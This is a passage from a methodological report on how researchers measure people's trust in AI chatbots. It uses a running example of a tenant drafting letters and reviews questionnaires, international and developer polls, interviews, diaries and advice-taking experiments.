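An investigator can avoid most of these problems by asking a few questions about the particular system the person uses. The items below are illustrations, and nobody has validated them.

1. **Ask about specific capacities.** "From 0 to 10, how well can this chatbot work out what you mean when you put something badly?" "How well can it tell that a clause in a lease is unusual?" The investigator should report each answer separately.
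2. **Ask what the system would get wrong.** "If ten tenants with unusual leases asked it for a letter, how many letters would contain a serious mistake?" "What mistake might it make that a competent adviser wouldn't?" Psychologists call such beliefs about how a system works and what it can do a "theory of machine", as In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains. Someone who pictures a database may worry about an out-of-date law, and someone who pictures guesswork may worry about an invented one.
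3. **Separate feeling from grasping meaning.** "This chatbot feels nothing about my situation." "This chatbot has no grasp of what a deposit is, and only produces words that fit." People should agree or disagree with each statement separately. Their answers may still influence each other. In the experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), describing an AI as able to feel also led people to credit it with more thinking.
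4. **Record confidence.** "How sure are you of that answer?" A "don't know" option should always be available. Asking again a week later, in different words, would help to show whether the person has a stable view.

The second step needs care because trust, as defined here, includes expecting few mistakes. If the investigator counts answers about expected mistakes as belief in understanding, that belief will correlate with trust whatever users think, much as Ryan's definition settles the question in advance. It is better to keep these answers separate and use them to explain what a person means by "doesn't understand".

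Results also depend on how the questions are asked and who answers them. In one of the eleven experiments in the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), people favoured human art over AI art more strongly when they chose between the two than when they gave each a number. It would be worth asking some respondents to rate the chatbot's understanding and others to choose between "it grasps what this means" and "it only produces words that fit". The Sentience Institute found that people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, were less worried about the risks of AI than a sample from the polling company Ipsos, even after it adjusted for demographic differences. Results from a single pool of paid participants may therefore not hold for users in general.

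Suppose the tenant is certain that the chatbot feels nothing, has no firm view on whether it understands what a deposit is, and expects one bad letter in ten. Her remark to her friend suggested that she thinks the system understands nothing, but her answers show that she is sure only that it has no feelings. This report is about the trust of users like a second tenant, who might make the same remark and be sure that the chatbot only strings words together, but still expect nine good letters out of ten.

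## Asking people how much they trust: questionnaires and polls

If a researcher asks the second tenant whether she trusts her chatbot, the tenant has to guess what the researcher means by trust, and may answer about the company behind the chatbot. So researchers usually ask several narrower questions and combine the answers into a score. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

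Those questionnaires vary a lot. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) sorts 263 questionnaire items from 63 recent studies. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes a "troubling tendency" among new researchers to write their own questions without testing them first.

### How a questionnaire is built and checked

Most trust questionnaires consist of statements, called items, that people rate on a numbered scale. In 2000, Jian and colleagues created the most widely used one by grouping words that people link to trust in machines and turning them into 12 items, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the negative items, so that a 1 for "deceptive" counts as a 7, and average all 12.

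A newer questionnaire, the PT-LLM-8, is about the LLM a person uses most. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present it in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Each of its eight items begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and one continues "provide information that is factually accurate and reliable". Respondents answer from 0 to 10, because a longer scale picks up smaller differences between people.

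Researchers then check the questionnaire's reliability, which here means how consistently people answer its items. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the PT-LLM-8, *k* is 8 and *r* is 0.55, so alpha is 4.4 divided by 4.85, or about 0.91. Researchers generally call anything above 0.8 good. But alpha rises with the number of items even if the items are no better. With the same average correlation, three items would have an alpha of 0.79 and twelve would have 0.94. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust, since eight rewordings of "I like this chatbot" would have a high alpha too.

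It also doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. Researchers test that with factor analysis, the method that separated experience from intelligence in ratings of minds. They often specify in advance which items belong together, then calculate how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in people's answers. If putting all the items in one group fits badly and splitting them into two fits well, a single average combines two different attitudes.

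The last check is validity, or whether the score actually measures trust. It should be higher for a good system than for a bad one, and it should predict what people do. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested Jian's items on 270 Americans. Each person read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical app, which was described as performing either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good versions, a very large difference. People who readily trusted other people didn't score higher, so the questionnaire wasn't just measuring how trusting people are in general.

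The researchers also asked whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations. A statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor in it. This is weaker evidence that trust scores predict reliance than it may appear, because people stated their intentions just after rating their trust, about a system they had only read about, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close to being a trust item itself. A stronger test would give people real advice, some of it wrong, and check whether those with high trust scores followed more of it. The validation studies by Scharowski and colleagues and by Yankouskaya and colleagues didn't include such a test either.

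### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested that assumption and a newer questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI). The TAI has eight items, such as "The outputs of the AI are very predictable", which people rate from 1 to 5.

The study included 1,485 of the 1,500 people recruited in the US, after poor-quality responses were removed. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one of which worked well while the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled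 in both questionnaires.

Both questionnaires easily told the good systems from the bad ones:

| Average score | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Jian's items (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 1.78 | 4.13 | 1.86 |
| Distrust, Jian's items (1 to 7) | 2.13 | 4.60 | 2.63 | 4.69 |
| Trust, TAI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 1.73 | 3.14 | 1.65 |

The TAI also worked well as a measure of one thing, scoring 0.986 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers look for at least 0.95. Jian's items scored only 0.887 when treated as a single group. The answers instead formed two groups, one of trust items such as "reliable" and "dependable" and the other of distrust items such as "deceptive" and "underhanded".

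Two items did not belong clearly to either group. "I am wary of the AI" was related about equally to both, and "I am familiar with the AI" was only weakly related to either. Removing them and scoring trust and distrust separately raised the index to 0.961, but another measure of fit, the RMSEA, was still poor at 0.110, when it should be below 0.06. When Scharowski and colleagues tested each of the four videos separately, this improved version fitted adequately only for the bad chatbot. They recommend it over the original but want researchers to check it again on their own data.

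Scharowski and colleagues treat their result as further evidence that trust and distrust are separate, but say that their study can't settle the matter. In one supporting finding, the two scores related differently to people's feelings. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.40, while distrust did so at only −0.14. Distrust was more closely tied to negative feelings than trust was.

But all the distrust items are worded negatively, and people often answer negative items alike because of the wording. The trust and distrust scores also correlated at −0.67, so they share about 45% of their variation. That figure is hard to interpret because everyone saw one system that worked and one that failed badly, which would raise one score and lower the other. The correlation could be weaker among people who use one fairly good chatbot every day.

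A low trust score can reflect either distrust or a lack of experience. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no reason to trust or distrust it, while someone who has submitted an essay full of references it invented has good reason to distrust it. Both would get low trust scores, but only the second should get a high distrust score.

Scharowski and colleagues also imagine a user who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references, and they describe this person as high in both trust and distrust. It is simpler to say that the person trusts the chatbot with poems but not with references. In that case, asking about each task separately would be more useful than adding a distrust score.

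*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found the same two groups among Jian's 12 items but averaged all the items anyway. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against this. Reporting the two scores separately is safer, since readers can combine them later but can't recover them from an average.

### The main questionnaires compared

Jian's questionnaire goes by several names, which causes confusion. Scharowski and colleagues call it the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), and others call it the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS). Yankouskaya and colleagues list the TIAS and the TPA as if they were different questionnaires. The S-TIAS is a three-item version for measuring trust repeatedly during a task without interrupting it much.

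Moritz Körber developed a longer questionnaire for automated driving. Its "understanding" part measures whether the user understands the system, not whether the system understands anything. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), designed with robots in mind, separates trust in performance from moral trust. The Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), by De Duro and colleagues, separates how close people feel to LLMs from how willing they are to rely on them.

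| Questionnaire | Length | What it measures | Tested on | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues (TPA or TIAS) | 12 items | Trust and distrust, originally as one score | 1,485 people who watched videos; 540 who read descriptions | Fits badly as one score; several items presuppose a mind |
| S-TIAS | 3 items | Overall trust | Two studies that varied how trustworthy an AI system was | Too short to separate kinds of trust; tested against intentions, not behaviour |
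| TAI | 8 items | Trust | The same 1,485 people who watched videos | No separate distrust score; people watched the systems but didn't use them |
| Körber | 19 items | Competence, predictability, familiarity, developers' intentions, general readiness to trust, and trust itself | Automated driving | An overall average would mix views of the system, its makers and the user's own temperament |
| MDMT | 16 items in its first version | Whether a system is reliable, capable, ethical and sincere | Mainly judgements of robots | Moral scores may rest on few answers if many people think the items don't apply |
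| TILLMI | 6 items | Closeness and reliance | 1,000 people in the US | Low closeness doesn't show whether a user expects good answers |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 items | Accuracy, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and legality, as one score | 752 people in the UK who used an LLM almost daily or relied on it heavily | Leaves out light users; not tested against behaviour |

The TAI is a reasonable way to measure whether someone like the second tenant expects good work from the chatbot, because she can answer it without attributing a mind to anything. The same is true of most of the PT-LLM-8. For example, "unbiased and fair" describes the responses, so she doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot itself is fair-minded. But the PT-LLM-8's single score can hide differences between its items. On average, users gave their LLM 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics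 and only 5.9 for handling their data securely, and the second rating is mostly a judgement about a company.

### Items that presuppose a mind

Several of Jian's items are harder for her to answer. Calling the chatbot "deceptive" or "underhanded", or being suspicious of its "intent", seems to require believing that it has intentions. Agreeing that "The AI has integrity" seems to require believing that it has principles. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that the idea of ability carries over from people to machines more easily than the ideas of integrity and benevolence, which people may not see some machines as having at all.

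Suppose the second tenant rates her chatbot from 1 to 7 on three items about performance and three about morals. Another user is lukewarm about everything. Both people are invented, and so are the last two items:

| Item | Second tenant | Lukewarm user |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | 6 | 4 |
| It is dependable | 6 | 3 |
| I am confident in it | 6 | 4 |
| It has integrity | 1 | 3 |
| It is sincere | 1 | 4 |
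| It cares about my interests | 1 | 3 |
| **Average of all six** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

The tenant averages 6 on performance and 1 on morals, so she expects good work from something she thinks has no morals, good or bad. The lukewarm user expects mediocre work. Yet both score 3.5 overall, a little below the midpoint of 4, and a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that both are mildly doubtful. The average is close to useless for predicting who will send the next letter without changing it.

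The result also depends on whether the moral items are worded positively or negatively. Suppose the researcher replaces the three moral items with Jian's negative ones: "deceptive", "underhanded" and "suspicious of its intent". The tenant again answers 1 to each, because she thinks a chatbot has no intentions and so can't deceive anyone. Negative items are reverse-scored, so each 1 becomes a 7, and her average rises from 3.5 to 6.5. Her opinion of the chatbot hasn't changed, but her belief that it has no mind lowered her trust score in the first version and raised it in the second.

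Most people probably don't read the items so literally. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, people who called a system reliable also tended to say that it had integrity, perhaps because they took "integrity" as general praise. That is fine for measuring trust in the general public, since factor analysis describes how most people answer. But the pattern may not hold in a study of people who doubt that AI understands, because they are the most likely to take the word literally.

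The MDMT solves this by letting people answer "does not fit". The tenant could then skip the moral items, and her score would be based on the performance items alone. Researchers should report how many people choose this option, since it also shows how many think moral words don't apply to the system. They shouldn't count "does not fit" as a zero, because that would treat people who think the question makes no sense as if they had rated the system immoral.

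The moral items are worth keeping because people care whether a system works in their interests. In the second study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, another 270 people read about systems that acted with high or low integrity. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations lower for the low-integrity systems, a gap at least as large as the one for poor performance. However, a low overall score on Jian's items doesn't show whether a person thinks the system is incompetent or working against them.

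An AI's performance seems to matter more for predicting use than its human-like qualities. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 studies that used questionnaires. In one of them, trust in an AI's functionality had a larger total effect on people's intention to use it than trust in its human-like qualities.

### A poll of 47 countries

Pollsters can't usually ask each person a dozen questions about one chatbot. They ask fewer questions of far more people, and journalists then quote the results side by side. The largest recent example, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country. It comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to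 fund it.

Three of their results seem to tell a story: 66% of people use AI regularly, only 46% are willing to trust it, and 66% have relied on its output without evaluating it. It is tempting to conclude that people use what they distrust and don't even check it. But the three figures come from different questions, and not all from the same people:

| Result | Who answered | What counted |
|---|---|---|
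| 66% use AI regularly | Everyone | Intentional use in personal life, work or study, at least every few months |
| 46% are willing to trust AI | Everyone, but each person about only one of four kinds of AI | Being at least "somewhat willing" |
| 66% have relied on output without evaluating it | Employees, about their own work | Having ever done so, even "rarely" |

For the first result, the researchers asked people, "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?" Someone who used a chatbot every few months counted as a regular user, but only 38% used AI weekly or daily.

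For the second, the researchers asked "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?" and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions: generative AI, which includes chatbots; AI in healthcare; AI that helps managers hire and promote staff; or AI in general. The share willing to trust ranged from 42% for hiring and promotion to 52% for healthcare, with generative AI at 44%. So someone who uses ChatGPT every day but says they are unwilling to trust AI in promotion decisions could add to the impression that people distrust the AI they use.

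The 54% of people who weren't willing to trust AI included 35% who were unwilling and 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. If 66% of people use AI, as few as 1% could be both using it and unwilling to trust it. The real overlap is probably larger, but the headline figures don't show how large. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more also used it more, with a correlation of 0.48. One would expect the opposite if people mostly used what they distrusted.

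The third result comes only from employees. Of those surveyed, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, with 24% doing so "rarely" and 42% at least "sometimes". Someone who had once used an AI meeting summary without reading it closely would count. The figure is still worrying for employers, particularly as 56% of employees said that using AI had led them to make mistakes at work. But it doesn't show that the employees who skipped the check were the ones who distrusted the output. In the researchers' statistical model, employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement with it, so those who didn't check included some who trusted it.

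In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, while employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The researchers suggest that people learned about AI's limitations by using it. They may be right, but the results don't show that people lost trust in chatbots as they used them more. The researchers surveyed different people each time, and their comparison of trust leaves out generative AI, which they asked about only in the later survey.

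### How developers' trust went from 31% to 87%

Software developers make a useful comparison because they use AI heavily and often find out quickly when it is wrong. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but most of that increase probably comes from a change in the question.

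In 2025, developers rated how much they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. It also quotes a figure of 29% for trust in the same year, so there are at least three published versions of the 2025 result. In 2026, Stack Overflow instead asked developers how far they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work, and offered these answers:

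| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 developers |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

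The 87% combines the four answers that begin "I trust it". By far the most common of these is trust that depends on easy checking. A developer who would have said "somewhat distrust" in 2025, because the code often has bugs, could choose that answer in 2026. If trust is defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's errors, that answer describes little trust, because someone who uses only what they can easily verify isn't very vulnerable.

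The same answers could support a headline that 87%, 23% or 7% of developers trust AI, depending on what we count as trust. Leaving out the developers who chose easy checking or low-risk tasks gives 23%, who trust AI for many tasks. Counting only those who trust it with important decisions gives 7%.

Another result from the same surveys suggests that attitudes changed much less than the headline implies. In 2026, 62% of developers had a favourable view of AI tools, up from about 60% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). If trust had really almost tripled, we would expect favourable views to have risen by more than two points.

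The earlier fall in trust, from 40% to 29%, is also partly in doubt because the 2025 survey added a neutral answer. Some people who would once have chosen "somewhat trust" may have picked the neutral answer without changing their minds.

Survey results also depend on who answers. More than 30,000 people took the 2026 survey over seven weeks, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but fewer than half of them answered the trust question. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 31% in Italy. A change in where respondents live could therefore move the average even if nobody changed their mind.

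### What people may mean by "trust AI"

Stack Overflow asked specifically about output, but when pollsters ask about trust in "AI", people may be thinking of the answers it gives, the companies that make it, or its effect on society, and they can have very different views on each. The second tenant might expect good letters from her chatbot, refuse to let its maker store her bank details, and worry that AI will put her brother out of work. If she says she doesn't trust AI, it would be a mistake to conclude that she uses answers she expects to be wrong.

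The Melbourne study contains good evidence that people make these distinctions. Across all countries, 65% of people believed in AI's technical ability, for example to give accurate output, but only 52% thought it was safe and ethical. In Finland, where trust was lowest, half thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third agreed that they are safe and secure to use. A person can use AI because it is helpful and distrust it because of its risks without contradiction.

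The trust score in that study also combined different kinds of willingness. One item covered willingness to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", and another covered sharing personal information with it. A user who relies on every answer but never shares anything private would get a middling score, much as the tenant did when the researcher averaged performance and morals.

The strongest predictor of trust in AI in the researchers' model was confidence in the organisations that develop and use it and in the laws and safeguards around it. This correlation might arise partly because people who already like AI think better of the companies and the laws. But it also suggests that some of what people report as trust in AI is trust in whoever is in charge of it.

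A poll could test directly whether people use AI systems they distrust, but it would have to ask the same people about both use and trust, for the same system and task. For example, it could ask users of a named chatbot how often they use it for official letters and how many letters in ten they expect to contain a serious mistake. Separate questions could cover the company and the effects on society. The pollster would then have to publish combinations of answers, including how many frequent users expect most of the letters to contain a serious mistake.

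## Interviews, diaries and thinking aloud

Suppose a poll found that many people who expect serious mistakes from their chatbot still use it every week. The poll wouldn't show why. They might check every answer, use it only where mistakes don't matter, or feel that they have no choice. To find out, researchers have to watch people use the chatbot or let them explain their reasons in their own words.

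Researchers who ask open-ended questions also learn what people mean by "trust". Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, put such questions to 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% for when the answer has to be correct. Someone who doesn't mind an error isn't vulnerable to it, so the 100% hardly counts as trust in the sense used here. A questionnaire would have recorded a high score without the condition attached to it.

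### Bird-watchers who trusted an app but checked it

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, for *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023). They chose people whose knowledge of birds and of AI varied widely.

Most participants thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten and trusted it overall, but they didn't accept every identification. They were more sceptical when the app named a rare species or one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. Some played the app's reference recordings to compare the songs, or went looking for the bird. Four ignored any identification they couldn't confirm. Beginners often couldn't check the identifications. One said the app had been perfect "as far as I know", but admitted not knowing enough to notice a mistake.

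An expert and a beginner could therefore give the app the same trust score, the expert after checking it many times and the beginner because nothing had ever seemed wrong.

The researchers then asked about situations with higher stakes. Some participants thought it was worth recommending the app to a vet who couldn't identify a sick bird. Others expected it to fail, because a bird that puzzles a vet is probably a hard case. Several said they would use the app on a game show with money at stake if they had to answer quickly, but would otherwise consult a field guide or other birders. These situations were hypothetical, though, and the researchers interviewed only active users, which left out people who had given up on the app.

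### A survey of students and four interviews

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. The survey compared the students' overall trust in ChatGPT with how they rated seven of its qualities:

| Quality | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 |
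| Transparency | 0.44 |
| Ease of use | 0.44 |
| Handling of ethical risks | 0.44 |
| Predictability | 0.29 |
| Reputation | 0.23 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 (not statistically significant) |

When the researchers put all seven factors into one statistical model, only expertise and the handling of ethical risks clearly predicted trust. Students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others (3.06 against 3.35 out of 5), though the difference was barely statistically significant.

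The result for human-likeness matters most for users who think ChatGPT has no mind. It suggests that students didn't need to find ChatGPT human-like to trust it. But with only 115 students, the true correlation between human-likeness and trust could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3. Another possible explanation, suggested by the interviews, is that human-likeness attracts some people and repels others, and the two effects cancel out in a survey. Tom, a computer science student, sometimes liked the conversational tone, but Fernanda found it "absolutely terrifying", and Ella said that attempts to seem human made her feel tricked. Four interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is, so the next survey should ask about both.

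Tom also explained why he trusted ChatGPT to debug code: "either it gets it right or I still have the bug." He can see whether the fix worked, so he risks little. Ishaan, a postgraduate, had trusted ChatGPT to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

Students' trust in ChatGPT to find sources correlated more closely with their overall trust in it (0.31) than did their trust in it for any of the other 10 tasks in the survey. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, or relying too much on confident output. I'm wary of that reading because students trusted ChatGPT least for this task, rating it 2.19 out of 5. The correlation may only mean that the few who trust ChatGPT even to find sources also trust it in general.

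### "It's not actually understanding"

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept a diary for two weeks and then gave an interview, and 22 of them also shared chats. One participant, given the pseudonym Syrl, said that trust between people involves empathy and mutual respect. Syrl couldn't trust an AI in that way because "it's not actually understanding" what Syrl is trying to say. Yet Syrl used it often and had come to see it as a friend.

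For others, the system's lack of a mind was a reason to use it, because this removed one of the risks of confiding in someone. April reasoned that something without thoughts or opinions couldn't form an opinion about April. Seventeen of the 24 said they felt safer from judgement or gossip with AI than with people.

Participants also said it was crucial to their trust that the AI understood what they told it. They probably meant that it picked up the details of their situation and gave advice that fitted. That is close to Lin's functional understanding, so it needn't conflict with Syrl's remark. An interviewer who hears both claims should ask for an example of each.

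Some users who doubt an AI system still rely on it for part of the help they need. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a participant with depression said that a support chatbot can't have "that human piece" but called it "half the puzzle". Others want something that doesn't depend on the system being right. A student in *Beyond Tools* (2025) asked ChatGPT, rather than his friends, to approve his impulse purchases because he knew it tended to say what people want to hear. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that some of their 34 participants accepted replies they had recognised as manipulative because the replies were comforting, convenient or entertaining.

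People may also feel that they have to keep using a system. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students in the US, all but one of whom used LLMs. The researchers describe a cycle in which a failure, such as an invented fact, alerts the user to a risk. The user checks more or keeps some tasks away from the model, then finds a reason, such as the time saved, to tolerate the remaining risk. The next failure starts the cycle again. The researchers call this compliance, because students who refuse to use LLMs risk falling behind those who do.

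If they are right, daily use is weak evidence of trust. But they asked about strange assumptions the model had made and about trust that had grown or eroded, so it isn't surprising that the accounts describe many failures.

### Whom to recruit and what to ask

A study of sceptical users needs people who doubt that the system understands but use it regularly. For comparison, it also needs sceptics who have stopped using it and regular users who think it does understand. A short screening survey can find all three groups. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) interviewed people who don't use chatbots and began by asking which daily tasks were tedious, so that they could describe their lives before giving opinions about AI.

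Questions about a recent, real use usually work better than general ones. When Volpato and colleagues asked who is responsible if AI causes harm, most participants pictured a user in the abstract. The researchers warn that people might answer differently about harm to themselves. Their interview guide also includes an early question about what trusting AI means. This helps define "trust" but makes it hard to tell whether participants would have used the word unprompted.

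The interview questions that Kim and colleagues printed don't contain the word "trust" at all. An interviewer could adapt them for the tenant like this:

1. "Tell me about the last time you used a chatbot for something that mattered. Could you open the conversation?"
2. "What did you do with the answer? Did you change anything or look anything up?"
3. "How could you tell whether it was right?"
4. "What would have happened if it had been wrong?"
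5. "Would you have done the same with ten times the money at stake? What would you never give it to do?"
6. "What do you think was going on when it wrote this?" If she says that it doesn't understand: "What would it do differently if it did?"
7. "How would you describe your attitude to it?" Only then: "Would you use the word 'trust'? For which parts?"

Asking people whether they check an AI system's answers shouldn't replace asking whether they trust it. In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found no detectable link between trust and checking (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Interviewers should therefore ask people why they checked.

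### Thinking aloud and keeping a diary

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. The tenant might read a draft letter and murmur "fine, fine" until she reaches a date that looks odd. The interviewer should say little more than "keep talking", because asking why she accepted a sentence encourages her to think up a reason. This method can reveal the unquestioning acceptance that Nguyen calls trust. But people tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so the researcher can learn more from the checks she skips than from those she makes.

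Trying the method on a few people first is sensible. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) used long think-aloud exercises with the first four of its 15 interviewees and then revised the procedure for the rest.

A diary shows how use changes from day to day. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients in China recorded their dealings with LLMs and doctors for four weeks and made 587 entries about consultations. The researchers contacted anyone who missed more than three days in a row. They used particular entries as prompts in the final interviews, so patients didn't have to rely on memory alone.

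Of the 42 people who began the study, seven dropped out or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten more whose entries were too brief or irrelevant, so those who remained may have been unusually keen. The patients earned $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for a day without a consultation, which gave them a small reason to consult a chatbot. Paying the same for an entry reporting no consultation would avoid this.

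### Coding the transcripts and knowing when to stop

Researchers then code the transcripts, which means labeling passages in them. Ideally, two people code some of the same transcripts separately, compare their labels and write down rules for the difficult cases. They might find, for example, that they need to split the code "says it doesn't understand" into one for lacking feelings and one for not grasping meaning.

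Raw agreement between coders can look better than it is, because two people who rarely use a label will agree on most passages by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply a label to 20 of 100 passages and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, they would both apply it 4% of the time and both leave it off 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.68 = 0.32), which gives about 0.69. That is decent but less impressive than the raw agreement of 90%.

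Many studies don't report such a figure. Viana and colleagues had two researchers code a sample separately and then discuss it until they agreed on everything. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026), a study of period-tracking apps, two authors reviewed 20% of the interview data together. In Volpato's study, one researcher coded the data and discussed the themes with the team. Using one coder is a reasonable way to discover what views exist, but a count such as 17 of 24 people holding a view then depends on one person's judgement, and a second coder would make it more credible.

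Researchers often stop recruiting at saturation, when new interviews no longer produce new themes, but they could still miss less common views. If a share *p* of users hold some view, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen interviewees holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view held by one user in ten, this chance is 66% with four interviews, 8% with 24 and 2% with 36. Interviewees are almost never a random sample, though, and a hundred interviews with enthusiasts may not include anyone who stopped using the system.

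### How interviews mislead

People like to sound sensible, so they may overstate how carefully they check a chatbot's answers. A warning sign is a report in which nearly everyone "always double-checks" but nobody describes a particular check. People may also say that a chatbot doesn't understand partly because they think that is the expected answer. More than half of Volpato's participants described stigma or conflict over their use of AI, and one felt "kind of stupid speaking to a robot". Someone who feels this embarrassed might play down how much the chatbot seems to understand. Asking how friends use AI, as Viana and colleagues did, can make it easier to be candid, but it is better to look at the actual chat.

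People also make up reasons afterwards without meaning to. The tenant may say that she sent the letter because it looked right, when in fact she sent it because she was tired. Some reports present such answers as causes, as in "users trust the chatbot because it is objective". Diary entries made within hours of the event help, as do records of what people did, but testing a cause takes an experiment.

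Sometimes a study changes the attitude it is measuring. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a hallucination, a false but plausible answer, and at least two seem to have lost trust immediately. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. The survey therefore probably caused the loss for some of the 31% who reported a significant loss of trust. Asking about trust before showing the example would have kept it from affecting their answers.

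The same study argues that its 192 varied participants make its results representative of people from similar cultures. But the researchers recruited volunteers through their university, LinkedIn and email, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias from self-selection. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) are more careful in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, which analyses Reddit posts about AI and emotional support. They warn that people who post there may not represent other users. A good report explains how the researchers found participants and how many dropped out, and doesn't generalise its percentages to all users.

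Finally, a writer can choose quotations to fit almost any conclusion. An article about sceptical users could quote Syrl saying that AI doesn't understand, while one about attachment could quote Syrl calling it "maybe like, you know, best friend". Both quotations would be accurate, and they come from the same interview. It is a warning sign if every quotation supports the theme or if a few people supply most of them. Volpato and colleagues guard against selective quotation by reporting how many participants are behind each theme and publishing the anonymised transcripts, so readers can check what else Syrl said.

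## Measuring trust from behaviour and scoring its calibration

Suppose the second tenant tells an interviewer that she never takes the chatbot's word on legal points. A researcher can test this by asking her legal questions, showing her the chatbot's answers, and counting how often she switches from her own answer to the chatbot's.

### The advice-taking task

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The person is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor. It usually works like this:

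1. The person answers a question alone and rates their confidence in the answer.
2. They see the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation.
3. They give a final answer, which may be the same as their first, and rate their confidence again.
4. They repeat this with many questions. The researcher knows the right answers and makes sure that the AI gets some of them wrong.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, chose between two possible predictions about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made their prediction again.

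The simplest score is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it as the "switch fraction", alongside an "agreement fraction", the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because a housing lawyer who ignores the chatbot will still agree with it on every question they both get right.

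When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers use the weight of advice instead:

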